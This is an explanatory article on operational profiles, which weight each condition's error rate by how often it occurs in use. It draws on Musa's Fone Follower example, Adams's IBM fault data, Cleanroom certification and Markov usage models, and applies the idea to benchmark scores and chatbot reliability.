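# Operational Profiles: Weighting AI Error Rates by How Often Each Condition Occurs

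## What an operational profile is and why an error rate depends on it

An operational profile lists the kinds of demand a system meets in use and the probability of each. The idea comes from software reliability engineering, which treats software failures statistically. Engineers have drawn tests from such profiles since the 1970s and 1980s, and John Musa at AT&T Bell Labs worked out a procedure for building one. The profile matters because software, and AI systems in particular, fails more often on some inputs than on others, so two groups of users can run the same system and meet errors at very different rates. Any single error rate quoted for the system therefore depends on an assumed mixture of inputs, whether or not that mixture is stated.

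### The terms and the formula

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a language model that answers billing questions for a company's customers. A *demand* is one complete use of the system that can succeed or fail. Here it could be a single reply, but Zhao uses the whole conversation, which ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a person, or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a set length limit. This choice affects the error rate, since a conversation with five good replies and one wrong one is one failure in six if replies are counted, but one failure in one if conversations are counted.

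A *failure* is a demand on which the system does not deliver the required service. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, judge a program against its specification, whereas *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, counts a failure whenever users cannot get their work done, regardless of the specification. Few AI assistants have a specification that covers every reply, so the assessor must write down the criteria in advance, including whether a refusal to answer counts as a failure.

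The *oracle* is the procedure for deciding whether an output counts as a failure. It can be an automated check, a human reviewer or another model. An oracle can miss failures or mark good answers as bad, and these mistakes affect the measured error rate.

A *condition* is a class of demands, defined by features observable in use, for which the assessor measures an error rate separately. Billing disputes in Spanish could be one. The *weight* of a condition is the share of demands in operation that fall under it, and its *condition-specific error rate* is the probability that the system fails on a demand, given the condition. All the weights together make up the *operational profile*, at whatever level of detail the assessor has chosen. The *probability of failure on demand*, or overall error rate, is the probability that the system fails on the next demand drawn from that profile. (IEC 61508,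 an international standard for safety-related systems, uses the phrase more narrowly, for dangerous failures of a safety function.) The formula is a weighted average:

overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

where wᵢ is the weight of condition i and eᵢ is the error rate within it. The conditions must not overlap, and between them they must cover every demand, so that the weights add up to one. Both sets of numbers normally come from samples, so the result carries uncertainty from each.

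Some lists of frequencies must be converted to weights before they can be used in the formula. The RIT slides give a profile for a word processor in which inserting text and checking spelling each have a relative frequency of 1.0 and saving a file has 0.04. These are ratios to the most common operations. The slides also count about 2,133 operations per session, including 1,000 insertions, 1,000 spelling checks, 100 repaginations and 25 saves. Dividing each count by the total gives inserting text a weight of about 47% and saving just over 1%.

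The weighted average follows from a more basic sum. Frankl and colleagues give every possible input a probability of occurring in operation and a label, 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it succeeds. The probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs labelled 1. Nobody can list every input of a real system, so assessors sort inputs into conditions. A condition's weight is the total probability of its inputs, and its error rate is the fraction of that weight that comes from failing inputs. Multiplying the two gives the probability that an input belongs to that condition and causes a failure, and adding these products across all conditions gives the original sum.

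The error rate within a condition also depends on use, because it is an average over the inputs that users bring. Zhao cites a result by Sclar and colleagues, who changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Two groups of users who ask the same questions in different formats could get quite different error rates.

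### The smallest example

Suppose a model errs on 1% of easy inputs and 10% of hard ones. A casual user, 95% of whose inputs are easy, sees an overall error rate of

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

A specialist, half of whose inputs are hard, sees

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

The specialist meets nearly four times as many errors as the casual user, even though both use the same model. Rare conditions also deserve more attention than their weights suggest. Hard inputs make up 5% of the casual user's demands but cause about a third of that user's failures. An assessor who left them out would report an error rate of 1% instead of 1.45%.

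The gap widens over repeated use. If p is the overall error rate and demands are independent draws from the profile, the probability of completing N demands without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which Frankl and colleagues call the reliability of the program. Over 20 demands, the casual user has a 75% chance of seeing no error, and the specialist has a 32% chance.

Reliability in this sense differs from safety, which is freedom from intolerable harm, and from security, which is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that fails often but harmlessly is safe but unreliable, while a system whose rare failures are catastrophic can be reliable but unsafe.

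### Why fixed software gets a probability

Software does not wear out, but a conventional program that fails on an input will fail on it again in the same circumstances until someone repairs it. Engineers call such failures "systematic", as opposed to the "random" failures of hardware. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls this terminology very misleading. It seems to leave no room for probability, but the time of the next software failure is uncertain, just as it is for a machine part, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next turn up.

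Zhao separates the assessor's uncertainty about which inputs trigger failure from the uncertainty about which inputs users will submit. Testing reduces the first, but the second would remain even if the assessor had a complete list of failing inputs, because users decide what to ask.

Language models add another source of chance. Many of them produce text by sampling, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Frankl and colleagues assume a program that always gives the same result for the same input, but the formula still works if a probability between 0 and 1 replaces each input's label of 0 or 1.

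Littlewood writes that when people speak loosely of a product's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. He adds that the reliability models of the time could not use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. Weighting the error rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs in the new environment makes such a prediction possible, but only if the error rate within each condition is the same in both environments.

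### Debug testing and operational testing

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two purposes of testing. In *debug testing*, the tester looks for failures so that developers can remove their causes, and chooses inputs that seem likely to fail, such as extreme values or odd combinations. In *operational testing*, the tester draws demands at random, each with the probability it has in use, and observes which ones fail. If 15 of 1,000 such demands fail, 1.5% is a direct estimate of the overall error rate.

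A debug test gives no such estimate. Frankl and colleagues write that when testers select inputs in any other way, the chance of meeting a failure "bears no necessary relation to the failure probability in operational use". For example, a red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) might get bad answers to 40% of its prompts from a model that fails on one ordinary request in a thousand.

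Debug testing can still be the better way to improve a system. Frankl and colleagues compared debug and operational testing by the failure probability that remains once developers have fixed every failure found. In their simplest case, the program has a single region of failing inputs. Each user demand hits that region with probability q, and each debug test hits it with probability d. After T tests, the expected remaining failure probability is q(1 − d)ᵀ with debug testing and q(1 − q)ᵀ with operational testing, so debug testing does better whenever d is larger than q.

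Suppose the probability of failure in operation, q, is one in 1,000, and testers can run 1,000 tests. Operational testing then leaves, on average, about 37% of the original failure probability. Debug testing leaves almost none of it if the testers' hunches are good and each test has a one in 100 chance, d, of triggering the failure. If their hunches are poor and d is one in 10,000, debug testing leaves 90%. These figures assume that testers notice every failure and that every repair works.

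When a program has several failing regions, the testing method that finds more failures can leave the program less reliable than the other method would, because users may rarely encounter the failures it finds. When a system already fails very rarely, operational tests will seldom find anything, and only debug testing offers some hope of improving it further, though debug testing cannot demonstrate the resulting reliability.

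### Adams's study of IBM software

Ed Adams's 1984 analysis of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products showed how rarely users encounter some faults. He grouped the faults into classes by how long the software would run, on average, before each one caused a failure. In *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, Cobb and Mills (1990) averaged his figures over the nine products and calculated how much each class contributes to the failures that a typical user sees.

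| Average time for one fault to show itself (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures seen by users |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years on average. The two classes with the lowest failure rates per fault contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two with the highest rates contain 1.4% of the faults but cause 53.7% of the failures. The pattern varies little between products. In Adams's full table, which Littlewood reprints, the class with the lowest rate contains between 31.2% and 34.3% of each product's faults.

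A count of faults is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, defines the "size" of a fault as the probability that it makes the software fail on a randomly chosen test case. This probability depends on the operational profile, so the same fault can be large for one user and negligible for another.

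Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that testing according to usage is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through the program. This figure warrants more caution than the table because it assumes that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one, and because Cobb and Mills were arguing for a development method built on usage testing.

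Adams's faults were defects in conventional code, and a neural network has no comparable list of defects. Even for conventional code, Frankl and colleagues prefer to avoid the word "fault", because many different changes can fix the same failure and none of them is the single correct repair. The closest AI equivalent of a bug count is a count of the prompts on which a model fails. It has the same weakness, because it leaves out how often people send those prompts.

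### A benchmark average has weights too

AI developers commonly report an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. This average weights each type of question by its share of the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark contains 400 easy questions and 600 hard ones. The model from the earlier example would have an error rate of 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4% on it, which matches neither the casual user's error rate nor the specialist's. Hard questions get a weight of 60% only because the benchmark's creators included that many. Giving each subject equal weight instead amounts to assuming that users ask about every subject equally often.

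Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues likewise point out that a language model benchmark implicitly represents some distribution of use, which may not match that of any actual users. They find that even two earlier statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores assume that the test questions represent operation. If the questions don't, narrowing the uncertainty interval does not correct the weights.

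The effect can be large. In one evaluation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resembled the first set and 10% resembled the second, the user would meet errors about 13% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the error rate would be about 41%. These proportions are hypothetical, since nobody counted how often real users bring each kind of task.

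Zhao considers benchmarks made of deliberately difficult tasks closer to debug testing than to operational testing. He says a benchmark can still support a claim about operation if the assessor supplies an explicit way of judging failure, a justified link between the questions and the operational profile, and a statistical estimate with its uncertainty. The link is much easier to make when the developer publishes a separate score for each condition, because users can then apply their own weights, which they can't do with only the average. For example, an average error rate of 6.4% could also come from a model that errs on 6.4% of easy questions and 6.4% of hard ones, and the casual user would then see 6.4% errors instead of 1.45%.

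## How Musa's method builds a profile and tests from it

John Musa's method bases its weights on evidence about how customers use a system, while the weights in a benchmark average come from the people who assembled the questions. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traces the idea to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues. They wanted tests to resemble real use so that reliability measurements would reflect it. Engineers later also used profiles to decide where to spend development effort.

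Musa usually explained the method with one example, a call-forwarding service he named Fone Follower. He adapted it from an AT&T project, changing some details to protect proprietary data. Musa's StickyMinds article for software testers, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, describes how the service works. Subscribers phone in the numbers where they want to be reached at different times, and the service forwards incoming voice calls and faxes there. If nobody answers a voice call, the service pages the subscriber (if they have a pager) and then sends the caller to voice mail.

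### Five steps from users to probabilities

The profile's basic unit is the *operation*. In *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, Williams and Musa (2014) define it as a major task, such as processing a fax call, that the system performs for some initiator before it returns control and a new operation can start. Each operation serves as a condition with its own weight and error rate. Their slides, which Williams adapted from Musa's course, describe five steps for building the profile.

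The analyst first identifies everyone and everything that can start an operation. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide from one of Musa's lectures, lists users, external systems and the system itself. To find the users, the analyst lists the types of customer who buy the product, then works out from them the types of user who operate it. Administrators and maintenance staff are easy to forget. For Fone Follower, *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation* (Briand, 2010) lists subscribers, system administrators, the telephone network (which delivers the incoming calls) and Fone Follower itself, which audits its own database.

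The next step is to list the operations each initiator can start, using requirements, user manuals, prototypes, earlier releases and conversations with expected users. The list should include housekeeping, such as cleaning up data. Operations should differ enough that testing one could reveal faults that testing another would miss. Williams and Musa's rough guideline is that they should differ by more than 100 lines of code.

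At least one expert for each type of initiator then reviews the list. The reviewers check that it is complete, that each operation is short enough for testers to run many of them, and that no entry is only part of an operation, such as displaying a result. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred entries.

In the fourth step, the analyst finds out how often each operation occurs. Logs from an earlier release or a similar system are the obvious source. For a new product, Musa recommends asking the business side of the company, because managers seldom approve a product without a business case that estimates how much customers will use each function. If there is no data, Williams and Musa suggest grouping the rare operations and giving each the same probability, or using the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing one another's. They also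 advise developers to make the software record which operations it runs, so that the profile for the next release can use real counts.

Finally, the analyst divides each rate by the sum of all the rates to get probabilities. In Briand's version, Fone Follower performs about 100,000 operations an hour and 15,000 of them are fax calls, so a fax call has a probability of 0.15. Musa's *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (1999) gives the same probabilities, but Williams and Musa give fax calls 0.17, as does Musa's StickyMinds article.

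| Operation | Occurrences per hour (Briand) | Probability (Briand; Musa) | Probability (Williams and Musa) | Test cases out of 500 (Williams and Musa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 18,000 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 105 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 17,000 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 95 |
| Fax call | 15,000 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after page | 12,000 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 65 |
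| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 17,000 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after page | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Enter forwarding numbers | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 45 |
| Audit part of the phone number database | 900 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 5 |
| Add a subscriber | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Delete a subscriber | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 |

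Neither set of probabilities is a measurement of real use, since Musa altered the example for teaching.

### The layered profile of 1993

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, develops the list of operations through five profiles of increasing detail. The customer profile gives the share of use that comes from each type of customer, and the user profile divides that share among types of user. The system-mode profile divides it again among ways of running the system, such as normal traffic, overload and maintenance. The functional profile gives the probability of each task as users understand it, so a team can write it before designing the software. The operational profile replaces those tasks with the operations the software performs, and one task may become several operations.

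The probabilities multiply down the layers. Suppose that businesses account for 60% of Fone Follower's use and individuals for 40%, and that faxes make up 25% of business use and 5% of individual use. The weight of the fax operation is then

0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%

If individuals later account for 60% of use, the analyst can recalculate the weight as 13% without counting faxes again, as long as neither group has changed its habits. This is the main advantage of the layers, because a company usually knows who its customers are well before it knows what they do with a new product. The later five-step procedure is quicker, but it uses customer and user types only to find initiators, so the analyst must re-estimate the weights when the mix of customers changes.

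### Setting the objective

The team also decides how reliable the product needs to be. Musa expresses this as a *failure intensity*, the number of failures per unit of time or work. He notes that units of work, such as telephone calls or pages printed, relate directly to what customers care about. The objective for Fone Follower is 200 failures per million calls, or one in 5,000.

Subscribers can't tell whether a call failed because of Fone Follower, its operating system or the telephone network, so the objective covers all of them. Williams and Musa subtract the failures they expect from the parts that the team does not write. The US telephone network accounts for 95 failures per million calls, the hardware for 1 and the operating system for 4:

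200 − 95 − 1 − 4 = 100

The new software may therefore fail on up to 100 calls per million. This subtraction assumes that a failure in any part makes the whole call fail. It also ignores calls on which two parts fail at once, but that makes little difference at such low rates. Errors in the other figures matter more. If the network caused 150 failures per million calls, the software would be allowed only 45.

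### From the profile to the tests

The team first decides how many test cases to write. In Williams and Musa's example, a rule of thumb of 8 new test cases per thousand lines of code suggests 640 for 80,000 lines. The budget would pay for 800, but the staff only have time to prepare 600, so the team settles on that number. The allocation for the base product, which leaves out variations such as a Japanese version, starts from 500. Each operation receives test cases in proportion to its probability. Fax calls get 17% of them, or 85, a figure Musa repeats in his StickyMinds article. With the probability of 0.15 in his 1999 conference paper, they would get 75.

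Williams and Musa justify proportional allocation with a small example. Operation A makes up 90% of use and operation B 10%. Each has 10 faults, and a team has 10 hours to fix them at one fault an hour. If the team divides its time equally, 5 faults remain in each operation, and weighting them by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Spending all ten hours on A would lower the total further, to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the example doesn't show that proportional allocation is best. But in practice each fault takes longer to find as faults become scarcer, and a team that never tests B can't discover that B is worse than expected, so allocating in proportion to use is a reasonable compromise.

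Musa's method does not use frequencies within an operation. Testers sort the possible inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups that the software should process in the same way, and choose among the classes with equal probability. For the fax operation, one class contains calls forwarded to numbers in the local calling area. Equal probabilities save the work of measuring how often each class occurs, but weighting the classes equally can distort the operation's error rate. Suppose the software fails on 0.1% of local faxes and 0.9% of long-distance ones. Tests split equally between the two would give an error rate of 0.5% for the operation. If 80% of real faxes are local, the true rate is 0.26%, about half as high. When the classes within an operation have very different error rates, it is safer to make them separate conditions and measure how often each one occurs.

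Proportional allocation also gives no test cases to the three rarest operations in the table. Williams and Musa's remedy is to give every operation at least one, which covers adding and deleting subscribers. Recovery from a hardware failure needs more, because it is a *critical operation*, one whose failure would do great harm to people, costs or the system's ability to work. They give it an objective of its own, 0.025 failures per million calls, and divide the system's objective by this figure to get an acceleration factor:

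100 ÷ 0.025 = 4,000

The number of test cases is then 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2.

Two tests are weak evidence about an operation as important as recovery. Recovery happens about once per million operations, so an objective of 0.025 failures per million calls allows roughly one failure in 40 recoveries. A recovery procedure that failed a quarter of the time would still have a 56% chance of passing both tests. When rare operations get extra tests, the share of failed tests also no longer estimates the overall error rate, unless the assessor corrects for the extra weight.

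Testers first run each new test case on its own, with as little interference from other activity as possible. They then run a load test, picking operations at random according to the profile and running many at once under conditions like those in the field. This operational testing usually takes at least several times as long as the other tests combined. After each build, testers also repeat all the critical test cases and a random selection of the others, to catch faults that a repair has introduced.

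### Comparing failures with the objective

While developers repair faults, the team tracks the ratio of the current failure intensity to the objective. In Fone Follower's test this ratio starts near 16, which Musa considers normal. A sustained rise can mean that developers are changing the software without enough control, or that testers have changed how often they run each operation. In theory the team could release the product when the ratio reaches 1, but Musa waits for 0.5 to allow for error in the estimate. If the deadline arrives first, the team can defer some features, revise the balance between reliability, cost and schedule, or work longer hours.

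Estimating the current intensity takes a statistical model, because each repair changes the software and makes earlier failures less informative. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe two such models. In the basic model, every repair lowers the failure intensity by the same amount on average:

λ(τ) = λ₀ exp(−λ₀τ/ν₀)

Here τ is the processor time that the software has used in testing, λ₀ is the failure intensity at the start, and ν₀ is the total number of failures that would occur if testing continued forever. In the logarithmic model, later repairs achieve less than earlier ones:

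λ(τ) = λ₀ / (λ₀θτ + 1)

where θ controls how quickly the benefit of repairs declines. Musa and Ackerman recommend the logarithmic model when a few operations dominate use. It also fits Adams's finding that some faults cause failures thousands of times as often as others, since the frequent ones tend to show up early in testing. According to Williams and Musa, the basic model tends to underestimate the failure intensity and the logarithmic model to overestimate it.

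In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, the basic model's best estimate after 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time was 0.85 failures an hour, with a 95% upper limit of 1.47. The upper limit is 1.7 times the best estimate, so Musa's rule of waiting until the estimated failure rate is half the target would have covered this uncertainty. The rule doesn't cover the possibility that the profile or the model is wrong.

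### The demonstration chart

A team that buys a component usually can't repair it and only needs to accept or reject it. *Testing Faster, to Better Reliability with Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa, 1999) applies a reliability demonstration chart to Fone Follower's operating system, which comes from an outside vendor. Testers draw inputs at random from the profile and record every failure without fixing anything. At each failure, they multiply the number of calls so far by the objective to get t, the average number of failures a component exactly meeting the objective would have had by then. They then plot the failure's number (first, second and so on) against t on a chart with regions marked reject, continue and accept.

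Musa's worked example uses an objective of 4 failures per million calls, the same as the operating system's line in the budget.

| Failure number | Calls so far (millions) | t | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 1.25 | Continue |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | Accept |

According to Briand, the chart's usual settings allow a 10% risk of accepting a component that fails at twice the objective rate or more, and a 10% risk of rejecting one that fails at half the objective rate or less.

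A standard method called the sequential probability ratio test gives boundaries that satisfy both conditions. It compares two possibilities, that the component fails at exactly the objective rate and that it fails at twice that rate. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, then after n failures the evidence for the higher rate relative to the lower one is

2ⁿ e⁻ᵗ

Each failure doubles this ratio, and use without failure shrinks it. With both risks set at 10%, testers accept when the ratio falls to 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and reject when it rises to 9. Equivalently, they accept once t reaches 0.69n + 2.2 and reject if t is 0.69n − 2.2 or less. In Musa's example the ratio is 0.94 at the first failure, 1.15 at the second and 0.05 at the third, so testers continue after the first two failures and accept at the third, as they do on his chart.

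The formula also lets testers decide without waiting for a failure. After the second failure, t would reach the acceptance boundary of 3.6 at about 900,000 calls, before the third failure at 1.25 million. A component that never failed would pass after about 550,000 calls. A chatbot with an objective of one failure in 100 conversations would pass after about 220 conversations without a failure.

The decision applies only to the profile the testers drew the inputs from, so Musa and Ackerman expect the buyer and the supplier to agree on a profile before testing starts. The chart also assumes that the component stays the same during the test. If the supplier changes it, the earlier results are for a different product.

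### Costs, benefits and evidence

Williams and Musa estimate that a profile takes about half a staff hour per operation, which comes to 10 hours for 20 operations and 150 hours for 300. They say a profile for a small product takes one or two weeks, so the hourly figure probably leaves out some of the meetings and the search for data. In his StickyMinds article, Musa estimates that the whole method takes up to three staff days per person to get started and then accounts for 0.1% to 3% of a project's total cost.

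The article's main evidence of benefit comes from AT&T's International Definity PBX, a telephone switching system for organisations. Musa reports that after AT&T applied the method to two releases, customers reported a tenth as many problems, system testing took half as long and total development time fell by 30%. He adds that thousands of installed systems had no serious outages in two years. These are Musa's own claims, and by then he earned his living teaching the method and consulting on it. The article doesn't describe what else AT&T changed between releases, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the operational profile.

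Musa also cites a 1997 survey in which Microsoft reported using software reliability engineering in half of its development groups. Microsoft listed benefits including better test coverage and better estimates of how much testing a product needed. The survey is evidence that Microsoft found the method useful, but the benefits are self-reported, and Musa gives no figures for the reliability of the resulting products.

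Musa and Ackerman describe two studies by other engineers that compared predictions with failures in the field. At Hewlett-Packard, H. Dean Drake and Duane Wolting compared a computer terminal's failure rate in testing with its rate in customers' hands and calculated a conversion factor of 47,805. When they applied the factor to tests of a second terminal, they predicted a failure rate of 1.41% a year, and the observed rate was 1.58%. At AT&T, Dennis Christenson predicted failures in telephone switching software from 13 weeks of failure reports from beta testing, in which selected customers try a product before general release. His predictions for one release exceeded the actual failure intensity by at most 13% after two years, and those for a later release were 5% too high after one year.

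Both predictions were good, but neither depended on a carefully built profile. The Hewlett-Packard engineers assumed that customers used every feature equally, and their conversion factor corrected for the differences between testing and real use. Christenson's data came from customers, so it already reflected the right mixture of use. The studies therefore support the statistical models more than they support Musa's way of estimating weights.

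### What a list of operations leaves out

Two customers who perform the same operations equally often can still see different error rates, because they may have installed the software differently or may give it different data. In 2004, researchers argued that operations alone do not adequately represent the use of most industrial software, and proposed an extended operational profile that also describes how each customer has set up the software and the data it processes. For a chatbot, these details would include which documents a company has connected to it and how long its users' messages are.

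AT&T engineers had faced the problem earlier. Juhlin's *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (1992) splits the profile for an international telephone switching system into a *configuration profile*, which covers how customers set up their systems, and a *usage profile*, which covers what they do with them. He wanted to represent a wide variety of customers with a few test environments that the company could afford to build and that resembled real customers closely enough to predict reliability in the field.

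Each weight is the product of two probabilities. If 30% of calls pass through systems with a particular configuration, and 10% of the calls on those systems are conference calls, then conference calls on that configuration have a weight of 3%. The 10% has to be measured among customers with that configuration, because an average across all customers would give the wrong weight if, say, large offices hold more conference calls than small ones and also configure their systems differently.

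More detailed profiles are harder to build. With 5 configurations and 20 operations, there are 100 combinations to weight and test, and many of them will have little or no data. *Software testing with an operational profile*, a 2014 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, classifies profiles by their features, how much of the software they cover, what they depend on, and when and how engineers develop them. It also identifies many open research questions about defining and developing profiles.

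In response to doubts about accuracy, Musa argues that analysts can usually find or estimate occurrence rates without much difficulty, and that the advantage of having a profile far outweighs any errors in it. Briand, however, lists the difficulty of devising a usage model among the method's drawbacks. Musa's five-level maturity model for organisations adopting the method also allows for estimates, since he expects only organisations at the highest level to measure the profile that occurs in the field.

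Musa's argument is strongest when the profile is used to direct effort. A team without a profile still has to divide its time, and a rough estimate that fax calls are much more common than database audits will usually serve it better than an equal split. When the profile is used to state an error rate, mistakes in the weights directly affect the result. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a case at Bell Labs in which engineers used an operational profile to test a large industrial system. They found a gap between the reliability they expected and what they measured in beta testing, and attributed it to differences in the operational profile. Musa studied the effect of such errors in 1994.

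## How Cleanroom testing models whole sequences of use

A list of operations like Musa's gives each operation's share of use but not the order in which people perform them. The order matters for interactive software because what someone does next depends on where the last step left them. Methods for testing whole sessions grew out of Cleanroom software engineering, which Harlan Mills and colleagues at IBM developed in the 1980s. *Cleanroom Software Certification*, a book chapter on the method, describes Mills's and Musa's ideas as similar despite small differences in terminology. Both come from industries that certify a product by testing random samples of it under typical conditions of use.

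### Separate teams for development and certification

The name "Cleanroom" comes from hardware manufacturing and stands for preventing defects instead of removing them later. In *Zero-Defect Software*, Mills (1993) divides the work among three teams. A specification team writes an exact description of what the software must do and how people will use it, and splits the product into increments. A development team writes the code for each increment. A certification team compiles the code, tests it and sends any failures back to the developers.

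Cleanroom developers never run their code. They check it by mathematical argument, treating each piece of a program as a rule that turns every possible starting state into a final state. They work out what each piece does, combine the results for larger and larger pieces, and compare the outcome with the specification. Mills bans the usual cycle of running and repairing code because at least 15% of such repairs introduce a new fault, often a deeper one. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes an early project in which some parts of the software were verified and others debugged. Errors in the verified parts took about a fifth as long to correct as errors in the debugged parts.

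Only the certification half of Cleanroom applies to a language model. Developers can't verify the model because no specification covers every reply, but independent testers can still sample demands from its expected use and count the failures.

### Why random sampling supports a statistical claim

The specification team assigns a probability to each scenario of use, and the certification team draws tests at random from that distribution. This is operational testing, so the share of failed tests estimates the overall error rate. Because the draws are random, sampling theory gives the uncertainty of that estimate. A system that fails in 0.3% of sessions would pass 1,000 randomly drawn sessions in a row only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 1,000 passes and no failures can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%.

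Repairs complicate the calculation. Under Mills's 1993 rule, a certificate covers only software that has passed its usage tests without a failure. After a repair, testing starts again and the earlier results no longer count. The rule suits AI systems, since a new model version or system prompt creates a different system, but it discards a lot of data.

Earlier Cleanroom work used the failures instead of discarding them. Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, combined representative testing of successive increments with a statistical model that projects the product's mean time to failure at release. A simple model of this kind supposes that each repair multiplies the mean time to failure by the same factor, so that after n repairs it is

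Mₙ = A × Bⁿ

where A is the mean time to failure at the start and B is the average improvement per repair. If A is 10 hours and B is 1.2, ten repairs raise the mean time to failure to about 62 hours. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, which testers can fit to the times they recorded between failures. Musa's logarithmic model makes the same assumption about repairs. Currit (1983) had already proposed fitting a certification model to test times by least squares, and compared the results with those of the more common maximum-likelihood method.

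Such a projection can differ greatly from the raw test results. Cobb and Mills list a 12,000-line research project that its testers certified to a reliability of 0.9978 after 989 test cases and 36 failures. If all 36 failures came from those cases, only 96.4% of the tests passed. The certified figure must therefore describe the software after its repairs, and a reader relying on it needs to know how the testers accounted for those repairs.

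### Results from Cleanroom projects

IBM's COBOL Structuring Facility, which reorganises tangled COBOL programs, had 80,000 lines of code, 52,000 of them new or changed. Mills reports that it needed 179 corrections during certification, or about 3.4 per thousand new or changed lines. He puts typical code at 50 defects per thousand lines when first written and five or fewer after debugging, so the Cleanroom code had about as few defects before anyone ran it as ordinary code has after debugging. Cobb and Mills report that customers then found about 0.1 failures per thousand lines.

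A flight-control program for a US Air Force helicopter needed 76 corrections in over 30,000 lines of code. The developers delivered it in three increments, and testers ran each new increment together with the earlier ones. The first increment needed 27 corrections when tested alone, one more when testers added the second increment, and two more when they added the third.

These results come from the method's own advocates, and the figures vary between accounts. Mills reports that on a NASA program of about 30,000 lines that helps determine a satellite's orientation, the failure rate fell fivefold and productivity rose 70%. Cobb and Mills list a 50% improvement in quality and an 80% rise in productivity for what appears to be the same project. A slide in the University of Washington lecture *Cleanroom* calls the method's effectiveness "a controversial issue".

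Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment at the University of Maryland, in which 15 student teams built the same program using either traditional or Cleanroom methods. Mills says that the Cleanroom teams produced more reliable software even on their first attempt. But the programs had only 1,000 to 2,000 lines, and the experiment tested Cleanroom as a whole, so it can't separate the benefit of mathematical verification from that of usage testing.

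### Modelling a session as a Markov chain

Mills warned that testers of interactive software must account for how successive inputs depend on one another. Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, did this with a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where each probability depends only on the current state. A *usage model* is a Markov chain that describes how a session of use unfolds.

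Their example is a program with a menu of five items: select a project, enter data, analyse data, print a report and exit. Arrow keys move the cursor and the Enter key selects an item. The tester first identifies the facts needed to predict the effect of the next key. Here there are two, the cursor's position and whether the user has already selected a project. The second matters because the three middle items do nothing until a project is selected. Five positions and two project settings give ten states. Four more states represent the screens the menu opens, and another two mark the start and end of a session, for a total of 16.

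The tester next lists the inputs that can occur in each state and the state each one leads to, then assigns a probability to each transition. The best source for these probabilities is recordings of people using a prototype or an earlier version. If users pressed Enter 30 of the 40 times they were in a state, that transition gets a probability of 0.75. Where no recordings exist, Whittaker and Thomason give every transition out of a state the same probability. The chain then describes which sessions are possible but contains no evidence about which ones are common.

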